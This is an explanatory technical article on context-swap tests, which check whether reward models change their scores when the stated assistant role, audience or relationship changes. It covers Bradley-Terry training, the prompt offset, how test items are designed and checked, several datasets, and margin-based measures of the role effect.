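# Context-swap tests of whether reward models use role information

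## Reward models, roles and the idea of a swap test

A context-swap test checks whether an automatic scorer of AI responses takes account of who is speaking to whom. The scorer is usually a reward model, a program that gives an AI system's response a number for how good it is. Developers use these numbers to train chat assistants. The tester keeps the responses fixed and changes only the statement of who the assistant is, who will read the answer or how the parties are related, then checks whether the scores change as people would expect.

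Reward models come from a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing people two responses to the same request and asking which is better, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. Researchers call the language model in this last step the policy, a term from older work on reinforcement learning for the rule a system uses to pick its actions.

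### From a conversation to a number

A reward model takes a prompt and a response as input. In a chat product, the prompt often begins with a system prompt, which is text that the deployer (the business or developer offering the assistant) places before the conversation to set the assistant's role and instructions. In one of Lambert's examples, the system prompt sets up a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Software joins the system prompt and the turns of the conversation into one string, marks where each turn begins, and puts the candidate response at the end.

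Most reward models are language models with a small extra layer that produces a single number, the score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which developers take the score from the model's output at the last token of the response (a token is a word or part of one) and discard the outputs at every earlier position. The system prompt can affect that final output because it is in the same string as the response, but the design does not guarantee that it will.

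The system prompt may also be missing from the string. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a study of how to detect that training has used private documents, built the same reward model in two versions, one with a retrieved document in its input and one without. Changing the document could not affect the second version's scores. Similarly, if developers strip out the system prompt before scoring, a swap test would return identical scores because the reward model does not receive the prompt.

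The usual way of fitting a reward model rests on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, $r(x,y)$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. For each pair in the data, with $y_c$ the response that the person chose and $y_r$ the one that the person rejected, training tries to make this loss small:

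$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

As Lambert points out, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change it. Bradley-Terry training therefore does not determine the prompt offset, which is any amount added equally to the scores of all responses under one prompt. This makes it risky to compare scores across system prompts. Both responses in a training pair also share the same prompt, including the system prompt, so no single comparison in the data compares a response under one role with the same response under another.

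Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. This leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the score serves as the reward for each response the policy writes, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert warns that the score is at best a proxy for what people want and that optimizing it too hard degrades the result, so developers add restraints such as a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. In best-of-N selection, only the order of the responses to the same prompt matters, so if an assistant serves hospital doctors, the order has to be right for them.

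### Ratings and judge models

Some preference data consist of ratings, for example from 1 to 5. Lambert reports that developers most often convert these into pairs, so that responses rated 5 and 2 become "chosen" and "rejected" and the size of the gap is lost. For Llama 2, an open language model, Meta included the gap in the loss as a margin. It dropped this term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

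Other reward models learn from a label on each response separately. Outcome reward models, which developers use for mathematics and similar tasks, learn to predict whether a solution is correct. The reward models in *Behavioral Canaries* also learned from feedback labels on single answers. These labels determine the level of each score as well as the differences between scores. A prediction of 0.9 is therefore supposed to mean the same under any prompt, whereas a Bradley-Terry score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

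A judge model is a general language model prompted to score or compare responses, in place of a reward model trained for the purpose. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt of this kind from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then name a winner or declare a tie. The template has slots for the user's question and the two answers but none for the assistant's role or the kind of person asking, so anyone using it for a swap test must first add one. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, wrote scoring prompts with such a slot for the judge models they tested.

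Generative reward models fall between the two. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes them as models that write a critique of a response and then produce a score based on it. Their output resembles a judge model's, but developers train them specifically for scoring, so *RightDiff* (2026) lists them separately from off-the-shelf judges and from models that output only a number.

A scorer can handle responses one at a time or two together, and the difference also matters for a swap test. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) calls these pointwise and pairwise scoring. A pairwise judge may return only a verdict, such as "the first is better", without scoring either response. A test with two contexts then yields two verdicts, whereas a pointwise scorer would yield four scores. Pitis and colleagues used pointwise scoring for all but one of the models they tested, and compared the scores afterwards.

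### Roles that change the better answer

Role information comes in three kinds. One is the assistant's role. Suppose a mathematics website offers an assistant as a tutor on one page and as a calculator on another, and someone types "derivative of x² sin x" into either one. The calculator should return 2x sin x + x² cos x, but the tutor would do better to ask which rule applies to a product of two functions.

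The audience can matter just as much, because a correct reply that suits one reader can serve another badly. If a patient asks what a blood potassium of 5.9 means, they need to hear that the value is above the usual range and that they should ring the clinic today. If a hospital doctor asks, a more useful reply suggests repeating the sample in case the blood cells broke down in the tube, recording an ECG and reviewing any drugs that raise potassium.

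The last kind of role information is the relationship between the parties. Suppose a user asks for a message reminding Sam to pay £200. If Sam is the user's brother, "any chance you could send that £200 this week?" will do. If Sam is a client with an overdue invoice, the message should give the invoice number and due date. Any of these facts can appear in a system prompt or in a passing remark from the user.

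Pitis and colleagues explain such cases with a distinction from moral philosophy. The economist Amartya Sen drew it in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), an essay that the philosopher Hilary Putnam discusses in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004). Sen defines a value judgment as basic for a person if "no conceivable revision of factual assumptions can make him revise the judgment", and as non-basic otherwise. His example is the judgment that a rise in national income indicates a better economic situation. We can ask someone who holds it, "would you say the same if the circumstances were such and such?", for example, if the poor had become poorer and the rich a lot richer. If the person takes the judgment back, it was non-basic. The judgment against killing is basic for someone who could not regard killing a human being as justifiable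 in any factual situation.

A single case in which the person changes their mind shows that a judgment is non-basic, but Sen argues that no list of cases can show that it is basic, because nobody has considered all conceivable circumstances. A swap test is close to Sen's question, with a scorer in place of the person, and seems to have the same limit. One sensible reversal is enough to show that the scorer's preference depends on the context, but a preference that holds under every swap the tester tries might still reverse under a role the tester never thought of.

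Pitis and colleagues think that many, perhaps most, of the judgments that go into reward models are non-basic. In their examples, the best answer to a technical question depends on the user's education, the best answer to a medical question depends on whether the user is a doctor, and the best answer to an etiquette question depends on where the user lives. Annotators, the people developers pay to compare responses, are often told none of these facts and have to guess. Two careful annotators can then disagree because they imagine different users, and Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates as low as about 65% on questions with two options. The annotators' unstated guesses also affect what the reward model learns.

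A formula from the same paper shows what an ideal scorer would do when the context is open. Write $\Delta(x)$ for the lead of one response over another given only the prompt, $\Delta_z$ for the lead once context $z$ is known, and $p(z \mid x)$ for the probability of that context given the prompt. Then

$$\Delta(x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\Delta_z$$

Suppose 80% of the people who ask about potassium are patients, for whom the plain answer should score 1 point higher, and 20% are doctors, for whom the technical answer should score 2 points higher. Without further information, the plain answer leads by an average of (0.8 × 1) − (0.2 × 2) = 0.4 points. This average is a reasonable default, although Pitis and colleagues note that ordinary training on pooled preferences does not reproduce it exactly. But if a system prompt states that every user is a hospital doctor, the technical answer should lead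 by 2 points, and a scorer that still uses the default will wrongly rank the plain answer higher.

### Two contexts, two responses, four scores

One way to look for this fault is to add context to the input and see whether judgments improve. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) did this with models that judged whether requests and replies were safe. Information explaining the user's request made no significant difference on one dataset and helped consistently on another. The added text did not assign social roles, however, and adding it changed the amount of information the judge model had as well as the content. A swap includes the same kind of statement in both versions of the input and changes only what it says.

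The smallest version of the test needs two contexts and two responses. For the potassium question, the assistant answers patients in one system prompt and hospital doctors in the other. The question and the two replies are identical in both. The tester gets a score for each reply under each system prompt and subtracts. The table gives invented scores for two imaginary reward models.

| Reward model | Stated audience | Plain reply | Technical reply | Plain minus technical |
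|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Patients | 2.1 | 0.8 | +1.3 |
| A | Hospital doctors | 1.0 | 1.9 | −0.9 |
| B | Patients | 2.1 | 0.8 | +1.3 |
| B | Hospital doctors | 3.4 | 2.1 | +1.3 |

Model A ranks the plain reply higher for patients and the technical reply higher for doctors, as most people would expect. Model B ranks the plain reply higher for both. Changing the role in the system prompt from patient to doctor raises both of model B's scores by 1.3, so its ranking stays the same. A tester needs all four of a model's scores to see whether the role affects the ranking. The technical reply alone gains 1.1 points under model A and 1.3 under model B, so a tester who looked only at that reply might well conclude that B was more sensitive to the doctor role.

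Standard benchmarks for reward models do not collect these four scores. They report accuracy, the share of items on which the reward model gives the highest score to the response known to be better. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that scores on their benchmark correlate highly with performance in later use, and that models score about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on its predecessor. But harder items do not show whether a model uses the stated role if each set of responses appears under only one context. Suppose that on 90 of 100 items, the response that suits the stated role is also the one most people would favour with no role stated. A scorer that ignores roles can then reach 90% accuracy.

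Pitis and colleagues ran existing models on Preference Bench, a dataset in which every item comes with a written criterion for judging, though not a social role. UltraRM, an open reward model, picked the right response in 88.8% of cases with the criterion hidden and 91.0% with it shown. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge, went from 85.4% to 86.0%, and the smaller of two Llama 3 base models got slightly worse. The researchers attribute these small differences to the items, which were rarely ambiguous even without the criterion. A high score on such a dataset therefore doesn't show whether a model uses the context.

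A context-swap test presents the same two responses under two contexts, with a different response being better in each. A reward model that ignores the context prefers the same response both times, so it gets one item right and the other wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. Pitis and colleagues built datasets this way, and UltraRM scored 52.3% on them when the context was hidden.

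## Writing test items: the role change, the fixed responses and the expected direction

The writer of a test item records the request, the two contexts, the two responses and the expected direction, which is the change in score or preference that human judges agree the swap should cause.

### Earlier tests that changed half of the input

Researchers in language processing developed this design on simpler tasks. In natural language inference, a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, report that a classifier that read only the hypothesis labeled 69% of the pairs in a standard dataset correctly, compared with about a third for random guessing. Similarly, a reward model that ignores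 the system prompt can do well on an ordinary benchmark.

Kaushik and colleagues paid workers to rewrite the premise so that a different label became correct, without changing the hypothesis. The rewritten text had to fit the new label and remain coherent, with no unnecessary changes. Other workers rewrote the hypothesis and kept the premise fixed. Three people from a separate group then checked each pair's label, and the researchers reviewed the split votes themselves. They discarded about 9% of the data. BERT, a language model trained on the original pairs, lost more than 30 points of accuracy when the premises changed. A classifier given only the hypotheses, and trained on the original and rewritten pairs together, did little better than guessing.

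Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made similar edits for testing. They recommend that the people who built a dataset make contrast sets by slightly changing some of its test items, usually so that the correct answer changes. One of their examples is very close to a context swap. They change the claim that pupils should wear uniforms to the claim that schools should ban them, but keep the comment that uniforms emphasize social divisions, so the comment now supports the claim instead of opposing it. They estimate that one person can write 1,000 such items in about a week. They advise writers not to look at any model's output while editing, because doing so skews the items towards that model's particular faults. They also warn that a contrast set can reveal a fault but cannot confirm that a model is right. Sen saw the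 same limit in his question about changed circumstances.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) calls a test with an expected direction a directional expectation test. If a tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, a sentiment-rating program should not rate the tweet as more positive than before. The tester doesn't need to know the correct rating of either version. Ribeiro and colleagues took this approach from metamorphic testing in software engineering, where testers check how two outputs relate when they don't know what either should be. This approach suits reward models well because nobody can say what the correct score of a single response is.

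In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) criticize small edits for producing simplistic changes and prefer looser rewriting. The responses in a swap test stay fixed, so this criticism applies mainly to the contexts, which become monotonous if every item begins "You are a tutor". Writers can vary the phrasing from item to item while keeping it constant within each item.

### Three items, step by step

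The table gives an item for each kind of role information.

| Part | Assistant's role | Audience | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | How many moles are there in 36 g of water? | Why do leaves change colour in autumn? | Write a message saying I can't make it on Thursday. |
| Context 1 | You are the tutor for a school chemistry course. | Your answer will go to a class of seven-year-olds. | The user is writing to a close friend. |
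| Context 2 | You are the reference service for a school chemistry course. | Your answer will go to a group of plant biologists. | The user is writing to their manager. |
| Should win under context 1 | Start with the mass of one mole. What do you get when you add the atomic masses of two hydrogens and one oxygen? Then see how many times that goes into 36 g. | Leaves have green stuff inside that helps the tree make food from sunlight. In autumn the tree stops making the green stuff, so you can see the yellow that was hiding underneath. | Ugh, I can't do Thursday after all, sorry! Want to try next week instead? |
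| Should win under context 2 | About 2 moles. One mole of water has a mass of about 18 g, because the oxygen contributes 16 g and the two hydrogens 2 g, and 36 ÷ 18 = 2. | As days shorten, chlorophyll breaks down faster than the leaf replaces it, which unmasks carotenoids present since spring. Many species also synthesize anthocyanins at this stage, producing the reds. | I'm sorry, but I can't make it on Thursday. Would another day next week suit you? |

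The writer starts with a request that is ambiguous without the role. Such requests are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o sort 3,580 requests from five benchmarks. About 76% were open-ended, 19% were subjective and 18% lacked essential information, with some requests in more than one group. They then asked three language models whether each request needed more context, and all three answered yes for 1,881 of them. Their list of facts that users often leave out includes the user's expertise, age group and profession and the intended audience, as well as format and length, which are not role information.

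Pitis and colleagues kept only prompts that had no single correct answer according to earlier annotations. That filter would probably remove the chemistry item, which has only one right number of moles, even though a tutor and a reference service should reply to it differently. A better test is whether two competent people in different roles would answer the same words differently. The request should also leave the role open. If a user asks for an explanation "for my six-year-old", a context about plant biologists contradicts the request, and the scores depend on which of the two the reward model follows.

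The contexts in the chemistry item differ only in the phrase "tutor" or "reference service", and the school and subject stay the same. If the reference service belonged to a university, a change in preference might come from the older students rather than the role. The contexts also should not spell out the behaviour. "You are a tutor who never gives the answer" would test whether the reward model follows an explicit instruction, which is easier than working out what a tutor does.

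Malaviya and colleagues had language models write possible contexts as a question with a set of answers, such as "What is your level of expertise in biology?" with several levels to choose from. They wanted the answers to be realistic, to cover enough of the possibilities, and to be diverse, meaning that each would call for a different response. They recruited 251 people to check the contexts for 154 requests, with three people checking each request. By majority vote, about 90% of the answer sets were realistic and about 80% were diverse. Diversity matters most to a swap test, and about one set in five lacked it, so a writer who uses a language model for this step has to check its output.

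The two responses need to be about equally good apart from their fit to the role. Both chemistry replies are accurate and about 30 words long, and neither contains the word "tutor" or "reference", so a reward model can't favor one just by matching those words to the context. The leaf item is harder to balance because the biologists' version has more information. If the children's version were careless as well as simple, a scorer could reasonably rate the technical one higher for both audiences.

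In the relationship item, both messages apologize, cancel and suggest another time, so the choice depends on tone. But a manager is less intimate with the user than a close friend and also has authority over them. If a reward model fails the item, the tester can't tell which difference it missed. A second item could compare the manager with a colleague of equal rank whom the user knows equally well.

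The writer records the expected direction before running any reward model, then checks it with people who have not seen the label. Each reviewer should read one context and the two responses, in random order, and say which response is better. It is best to use different reviewers for the two contexts, since anyone who sees both can guess what the item tests. Some items need specialist reviewers, since most people cannot judge an answer meant for plant biologists. A third group can read the item without any context. Their votes need not split evenly, but if all three groups favour the same response, the role does not change which response people prefer.

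Even three reviewers per context are enough to remove most bad items. If all six reviewers guessed, the three assigned to each context would all choose the expected response one time in eight. Both groups would do so, and the item would pass, only one time in 64.

### The Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets

Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for most of these steps when they built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) datasets, which contain over 20,000 paired samples, each with a prompt, a context and a preference between two responses. The context in RPR Criteria is a short sentence describing what a good response should do, while in RPR Scenarios it describes the situation in which someone wrote the prompt. Neither version swaps social roles as such, although the scenarios often mention who the user is.

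The researchers started with 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset. For each prompt, they gave GPT-4 Turbo six categories of preference, drawn from a list of 40 that ran from factual accuracy to humour. The model had to write two criteria and two responses that met five requirements:

- Response A clearly wins under criterion X.
- Response B clearly wins under criterion Y.
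- Both criteria are reasonable, and a fair number of people would hold each of them.
- Both responses are of high quality.
- The prompt is realistic and complete in itself.

They told the model to choose criteria unrelated to each other and to avoid direct opposites such as "concise" and "detailed". They also ruled out superficial criteria such as the level of detail. These restrictions make the items more informative, because a scorer could otherwise get a concise-versus-detailed pair right just by comparing lengths.

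GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed its own proposals, with instructions to be critical and expect most to fail. About 32,000 pairs passed. For each criterion, the model next wrote a scenario of at most 100 words that implied the criterion without mentioning it. After another round of filtering, the researchers dropped any pair missing one of its halves. That left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing. Each pair yields two samples, one per context, which explains the figure of over 20,000.

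One item asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The criteria are the use of verified nutritional and historical facts, and attention to the economic impact on the food industry. In one scenario a high school student is writing for a nutrition class, and in the other the student is preparing for a business competition. The first response covers vitamin C and the Canadian origin of the topping, and the second covers sales and supply chains. Only the student's purpose changes, so passing this item shows that a reward model can use a stated purpose, but the model might still miss a change of role, such as from a friend to a manager.

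To validate the labels, the researchers answered 100 queries blind for each version, with response order and context randomized. They agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria (95% confidence interval 93.7% to 100%) and 95% for scenarios (90.7% to 99.3%), so error rates of 6% for criteria and 9% for scenarios remain plausible. Each query tested one context, but an item needs correct labels under both. If errors are independent, both labels are correct in about 94% of criteria pairs and 90% of scenario pairs.

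I think these figures are good for synthetic data, but the reviewers had designed the dataset, so they are a poor substitute for outsiders with their own views.

 

Agreement is also this high because Pitis and colleagues chose to avoid ambiguous samples, accepting that the preferences would be rather easy to judge once the context was known. The prompts are mostly in English, and every conversation has a single turn.

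### Datasets with less control over the swap

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, originally built Multifaceted Bench to test whether a language model adapts its own responses to the system prompt. They took 315 requests from five benchmarks. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three system prompts and a reference answer for each prompt. Pitis and colleagues later paired answers to the same request and used the system prompts as the contexts, which gave them 918 comparisons.

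These system prompts are closer than the RPR criteria to what a deployer might write, but each one combines four preferences, covering style, the user's background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. In one example from the companion training set, which Lee and colleagues made in a similar way, the user asks for a short Python function. The system prompt casts the assistant as a Python mentor, describes an audience that knows basic programming, and calls for several solutions and attention to ethics. Replacing it with another system prompt changes the role, the audience and the required content together, so a reversal shows that the system prompt had an effect but not which part of it was responsible.

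The labels are also less certain than those in RPR. Nine students reviewed the items, but only one student checked each request. They judged 70% of the reference answers to be good and 6.3% to be poor. The other 23.7%, about 224 of 945, answered the request but did not follow the system prompt. Lee and colleagues removed only 24 items, so at least 200 of these answers stayed in. Such an answer may well deserve to lose under the system prompt for which it is labeled the winner. The reviewers also did not compare each answer with those written for the other two system prompts, and a swap test depends on that comparison. When a reward model scores badly on this dataset, the items may be partly responsible. Pitis and colleagues suggest that the dataset's different purpose may explain the lower agreement.

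*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, reverses the order of work and starts with the responses. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each trait had five levels, and any two responses had to differ by at least eight levels in total across the traits. A language model then read all four responses and wrote a prompt for each, so that only that response suited the prompt. In a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, chatty one with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

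This procedure makes it likely that the responses really differ, which is hard to ensure when the contexts are written first. However, the whole prompt changes with each response, so the wording of the request changes along with the audience. The model that wrote the prompts had seen the responses and may have described their style too directly. Two language models reviewed the items, a third settled their disagreements, and the researchers inspected a random 20% by hand.

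### Items on which the preference should stay the same

A reward model could pass many role items with a crude rule, such as preferring technical vocabulary whenever the context mentions experts. To catch this, a test needs invariance items, in which swapping the context should not change the preference. Ribeiro and colleagues ran invariance tests of this kind on five sentiment models. When they replaced one place name with another in tweets about airlines, the models changed their predictions in 6.4% to 20.8% of cases.

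Factual accuracy is a good subject for such items. The writer can keep the leaf question, its two audiences and the plain answer about the yellow "hiding underneath", but replace the technical answer with a false one: "As days shorten, leaves absorb carotenoids from the soil, which displace the chlorophyll." The plain answer should now score higher for both audiences. A scorer that treats "plant biologists" as a signal to reward jargon will rate the false answer higher for the biologists, even though it got the original item right.

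Similarly, a message that cancels Wednesday instead of Thursday is worse whether it goes to a friend or a manager.

The false answer has to be plainly false. Explanations for children leave things out, and a biologist may regard a simplification as an error where a teacher does not. If the item depends on a disputed simplification, people may reasonably change their preference with the audience, and the item no longer tests invariance. Blind reviewers should therefore check these items under both contexts too. Only the preference has to stay the same across contexts, because the prompt offset can move both scores.

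Other invariance items change the wording of a context but keep its meaning. Zhou and Li wrote two paraphrases of every prompt and counted a reward model as consistent on a task only if it ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings. This standard is strict because four responses have 24 possible orders, and a model fails even if only the two worst responses swap places.

Invariance items are of little use alone, because a reward model that ignores the context passes every one on which its fixed preference happens to be right. A test has to include both invariance items and items where the preference should change, preferably with the same pairs of contexts, to show whether a model changes its preference only where it should.

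### When people disagree about what a role requires

Some reviewers will reject the expected direction of the chemistry item, perhaps because they think a student who asks a direct question deserves a direct answer, even from a tutor. Stating the context reduces such disagreements but does not remove them. Malaviya and colleagues had three people compare each pair of responses and measured agreement as the average share of votes that went to the majority choice. For responses written without the context, showing it to the evaluators raised agreement from 66–71% to 71–75%, but none of the increases was statistically significant. If exactly two of the three people agreed on every item, the measure would be about 67%, so 75% means that all three agreed on only about a quarter of the items, assuming that none split three ways.

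Agreement is probably much higher on RPR because GPT-4 Turbo wrote each RPR response to satisfy one of the two criteria, whereas these responses came from models that were not given the context. Malaviya and colleagues also found agreement of 77% to 83% on examples where one response met more of the stated conditions than the other. A writer can therefore prevent some disagreements by making the responses differ clearly on the point the role affects.

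For the rest, it helps to ask reviewers for their reasons. Suppose some imagined a student doing homework, and others imagined a student in the middle of an experiment who needed the number at once. These reviewers disagree about the facts, so the writer can add "Students use this service for their homework" to both contexts and run the check again. If the writer adds it to only one, the swap will change more than the role.

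If reviewers accept the same facts and still disagree, the writer should keep their votes. Suppose 60% prefer the hint to the worked answer from a tutor, but only 10% prefer it from a reference service. The majority choice then reverses between the two contexts. If the figures are 45% and 10%, most reviewers prefer the worked answer in both contexts, so a reward model should not fail for ranking it first both times. Reviewers still find the hint more acceptable from a tutor, so the tester can keep the item and check whether the worked answer's lead shrinks in that context.

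A stricter policy is to keep only the swaps whose expected direction nobody could dispute. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) applies this policy to user histories, which list a person's earlier choices between responses. It reverses some of those choices without changing the responses, then identifies every simulated user whose preferences fit the altered history. It keeps the item only if at least one such user exists and all of them prefer the opposite response. For social roles, this policy would keep the chemistry item only if the hint were the better response under every reasonable idea of a tutor.

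The strict rule makes failures easy to interpret, but it removes the cases in which a deployer might most want to know which response the reward model scores higher. Testers who follow it should report how many items they removed, and could score the disputed ones as a separate group.

The choice of reviewers also matters. Korean undergraduates aged 20 to 24 checked Multifaceted Bench, and people of that age may have little experience of writing to a manager. Workplaces also differ in how formal such a message should be. If all the reviewers come from one country, their votes establish the expected direction of the friend-and-manager item only for that country, and a tester who wants to use the item elsewhere has to ask people there.

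## Measuring the effect of the role on the score

Once the items are ready, the tester runs the reward model and gets four scores for each item. Suppose the item about autumn leaves produces these invented scores:

| Stated audience | Plain answer | Technical answer | Plain minus technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-year-olds | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Plant biologists | 0.3 | 2.4 | −2.1 |

The simplest measure is the score shift, the change in one response's score when the context changes. When the audience changes from children to biologists, the plain answer loses 0.9 points and the technical answer gains 0.4. People would expect both changes, so this reward model seems to use information about the audience.

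Now suppose another reward model gives the same scores for the children but scores both answers 1.5 points higher for the biologists, so that the plain answer gets 1.8 and the technical one 3.9. For each audience, the two models put the answers in the same order and the same distance apart, so Bradley-Terry training gives a developer no reason to prefer either model. Yet under the second model the plain answer gains 0.6 points from the same swap, which looks like a mistake.

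### The prompt offset

The proof takes one line. Let $C(x)$ be any amount that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the response, and add it to every score, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + C(x)$. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$,

$$r'(x,y_c) - r'(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) + C(x) - r(x,y_r) - C(x) = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ have the same loss on every training pair, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a study of combining several reward models into one, calls the Bradley-Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason. If each reward model has its own offset, taking the median or the lowest of their scores is meaningless.

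The context is part of the prompt. Write $x_1$ for the request with the first context and $x_2$ for the same request with the second. The score shift is then

$$r'(x_2,y) - r'(x_1,y) = r(x_2,y) - r(x_1,y) + C(x_2) - C(x_1)$$

The last two terms can add up to any value. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how well reward scores compare across prompts, derives the same extra term for a response scored under a prompt it was not written for.

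There is some evidence that the offsets do not average out over a few hundred items. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models and averaged the reward scores for each prompt and language model. These averages need not follow any pattern, because each includes an arbitrary offset, but a linear model given only a numerical summary of the prompt could predict them fairly well. For one reward model, it explained 46% to 59% of the variation on new prompts, depending on which language model had written the responses.

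Part of that pattern must be real, since language models answer some kinds of question better than others. But if similar prompts also get similar offsets, every context that mentions biologists could raise the scores by about the same amount, and averaging over 200 items would not remove that increase. Subtracting the overall mean score, a common step that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes, doesn't help either, because it shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the differences between prompts unchanged.

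The same paper proves that two reward functions that differ only by a prompt offset have the same best policy when training includes the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. A measure that depends on the offset therefore partly measures something that wouldn't affect a perfectly optimized policy, although an offset can make training less stable.

### When training constrains the offset

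Training on ratings is different. Suppose raters who know that the readers are seven-year-olds give the plain answer 4 and the technical one 2, and a reward model predicts exactly that. If we add 1.5 to both predictions, the squared error on each response rises from 0 to 2.25, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would stay the same. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show where the offset enters. Let $e_j$ be the error on the $j$-th of $n$ responses to one prompt, and $\bar{e}$ the average error. Then

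$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2 + \bar{e}^2$$

An offset changes only the last term. Training on ratings also pushes that term down, which moves the average score for each prompt towards the average rating. This helps a swap test only if the raters saw contexts like those in the test. Even then, raters may be stricter about anything written for specialists, and a reward model that copies them correctly will give both leaf answers lower scores for the biologists. The score shift would still reflect both how well the answer fits the audience and how strict raters are about specialist writing in general.

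Some developers constrain the offset without using ratings. *Helping or Herding?* adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\lambda\,\big(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r)\big)^2$$

The penalty pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. *ToolRM* (2025) uses the penalty for reward models that score an assistant's calls to software tools, and *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses it for one that scores mathematical reasoning.

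If the penalty worked perfectly on the leaf item, the plain and technical answers would score −0.4 and 0.4 for the children, and −1.05 and 1.05 for the biologists. The plain answer would lose 0.65 points in the swap and the technical answer would gain 0.65, whatever offset the model had before. In practice, the penalty competes with the rest of the loss and applies to the training pairs. Two carefully written test responses may both be better than the usual training responses, so their scores need not sum to zero. A measure that cancels the offset by subtraction is safer.

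### Margins, the general preference and the role effect

Let A be the response that should win under context 1 and B the one that should win under context 2. The preference margin is the score of A minus the score of B:

$$d_1 = r(x_1,A) - r(x_1,B), \qquad d_2 = r(x_2,A) - r(x_2,B)$$

Each margin uses scores from a single prompt, so the prompt's offset cancels. Pitis and colleagues also define a reward model's error in terms of margins, because the scores are unique only up to constant shifts. The margin change, $d_1 - d_2$, is positive when the swap moves the preference in the expected direction.

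In the leaf item, A is the plain answer and context 1 is the class of seven-year-olds. The margins are −0.8 for the children and −2.1 for the biologists, so the margin change is 1.3. Adding 1.5 to both of the biologists' scores would not change any of these three numbers. In Bradley-Terry terms, the reward model predicts that 31% of people would prefer the plain answer for the children and 11% for the biologists. The audience clearly affects the prediction, and in the right direction, but the model ranks the technical answer higher for both audiences.

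It helps to split the margins into two parts:

$$g = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}, \qquad e = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

The general preference, $g$, is how much the reward model favours A on average over the two contexts. The role effect, $e$, is how far each context moves the margin away from that average. Adding and subtracting gives $d_1 = g + e$ and $d_2 = g - e$. The model is right under context 1 if $g + e > 0$, and right under context 2 if $g - e < 0$. Both hold exactly when

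$$e > |g|$$

For the leaf item, $g$ is −1.45 and $e$ is 0.65. To judge both contexts correctly, the model would need either a role effect more than twice as large or a much weaker general preference for the technical answer.

The responses themselves can cause that second difference. Suppose the writer improves the plain answer, perhaps by correcting a clumsy sentence, and its score rises by 1.5 points for both audiences. The general preference becomes 0.05 and the role effect is still 0.65. The margins are now 0.7 and −0.6, so the reward model passes, although it is no more sensitive to the audience than before. A tester should therefore report $g$ and $e$ along with the number of items passed. If failures come with a large $g$ in the same direction on most items, the reward model may be giving long or technical answers higher scores regardless of audience.

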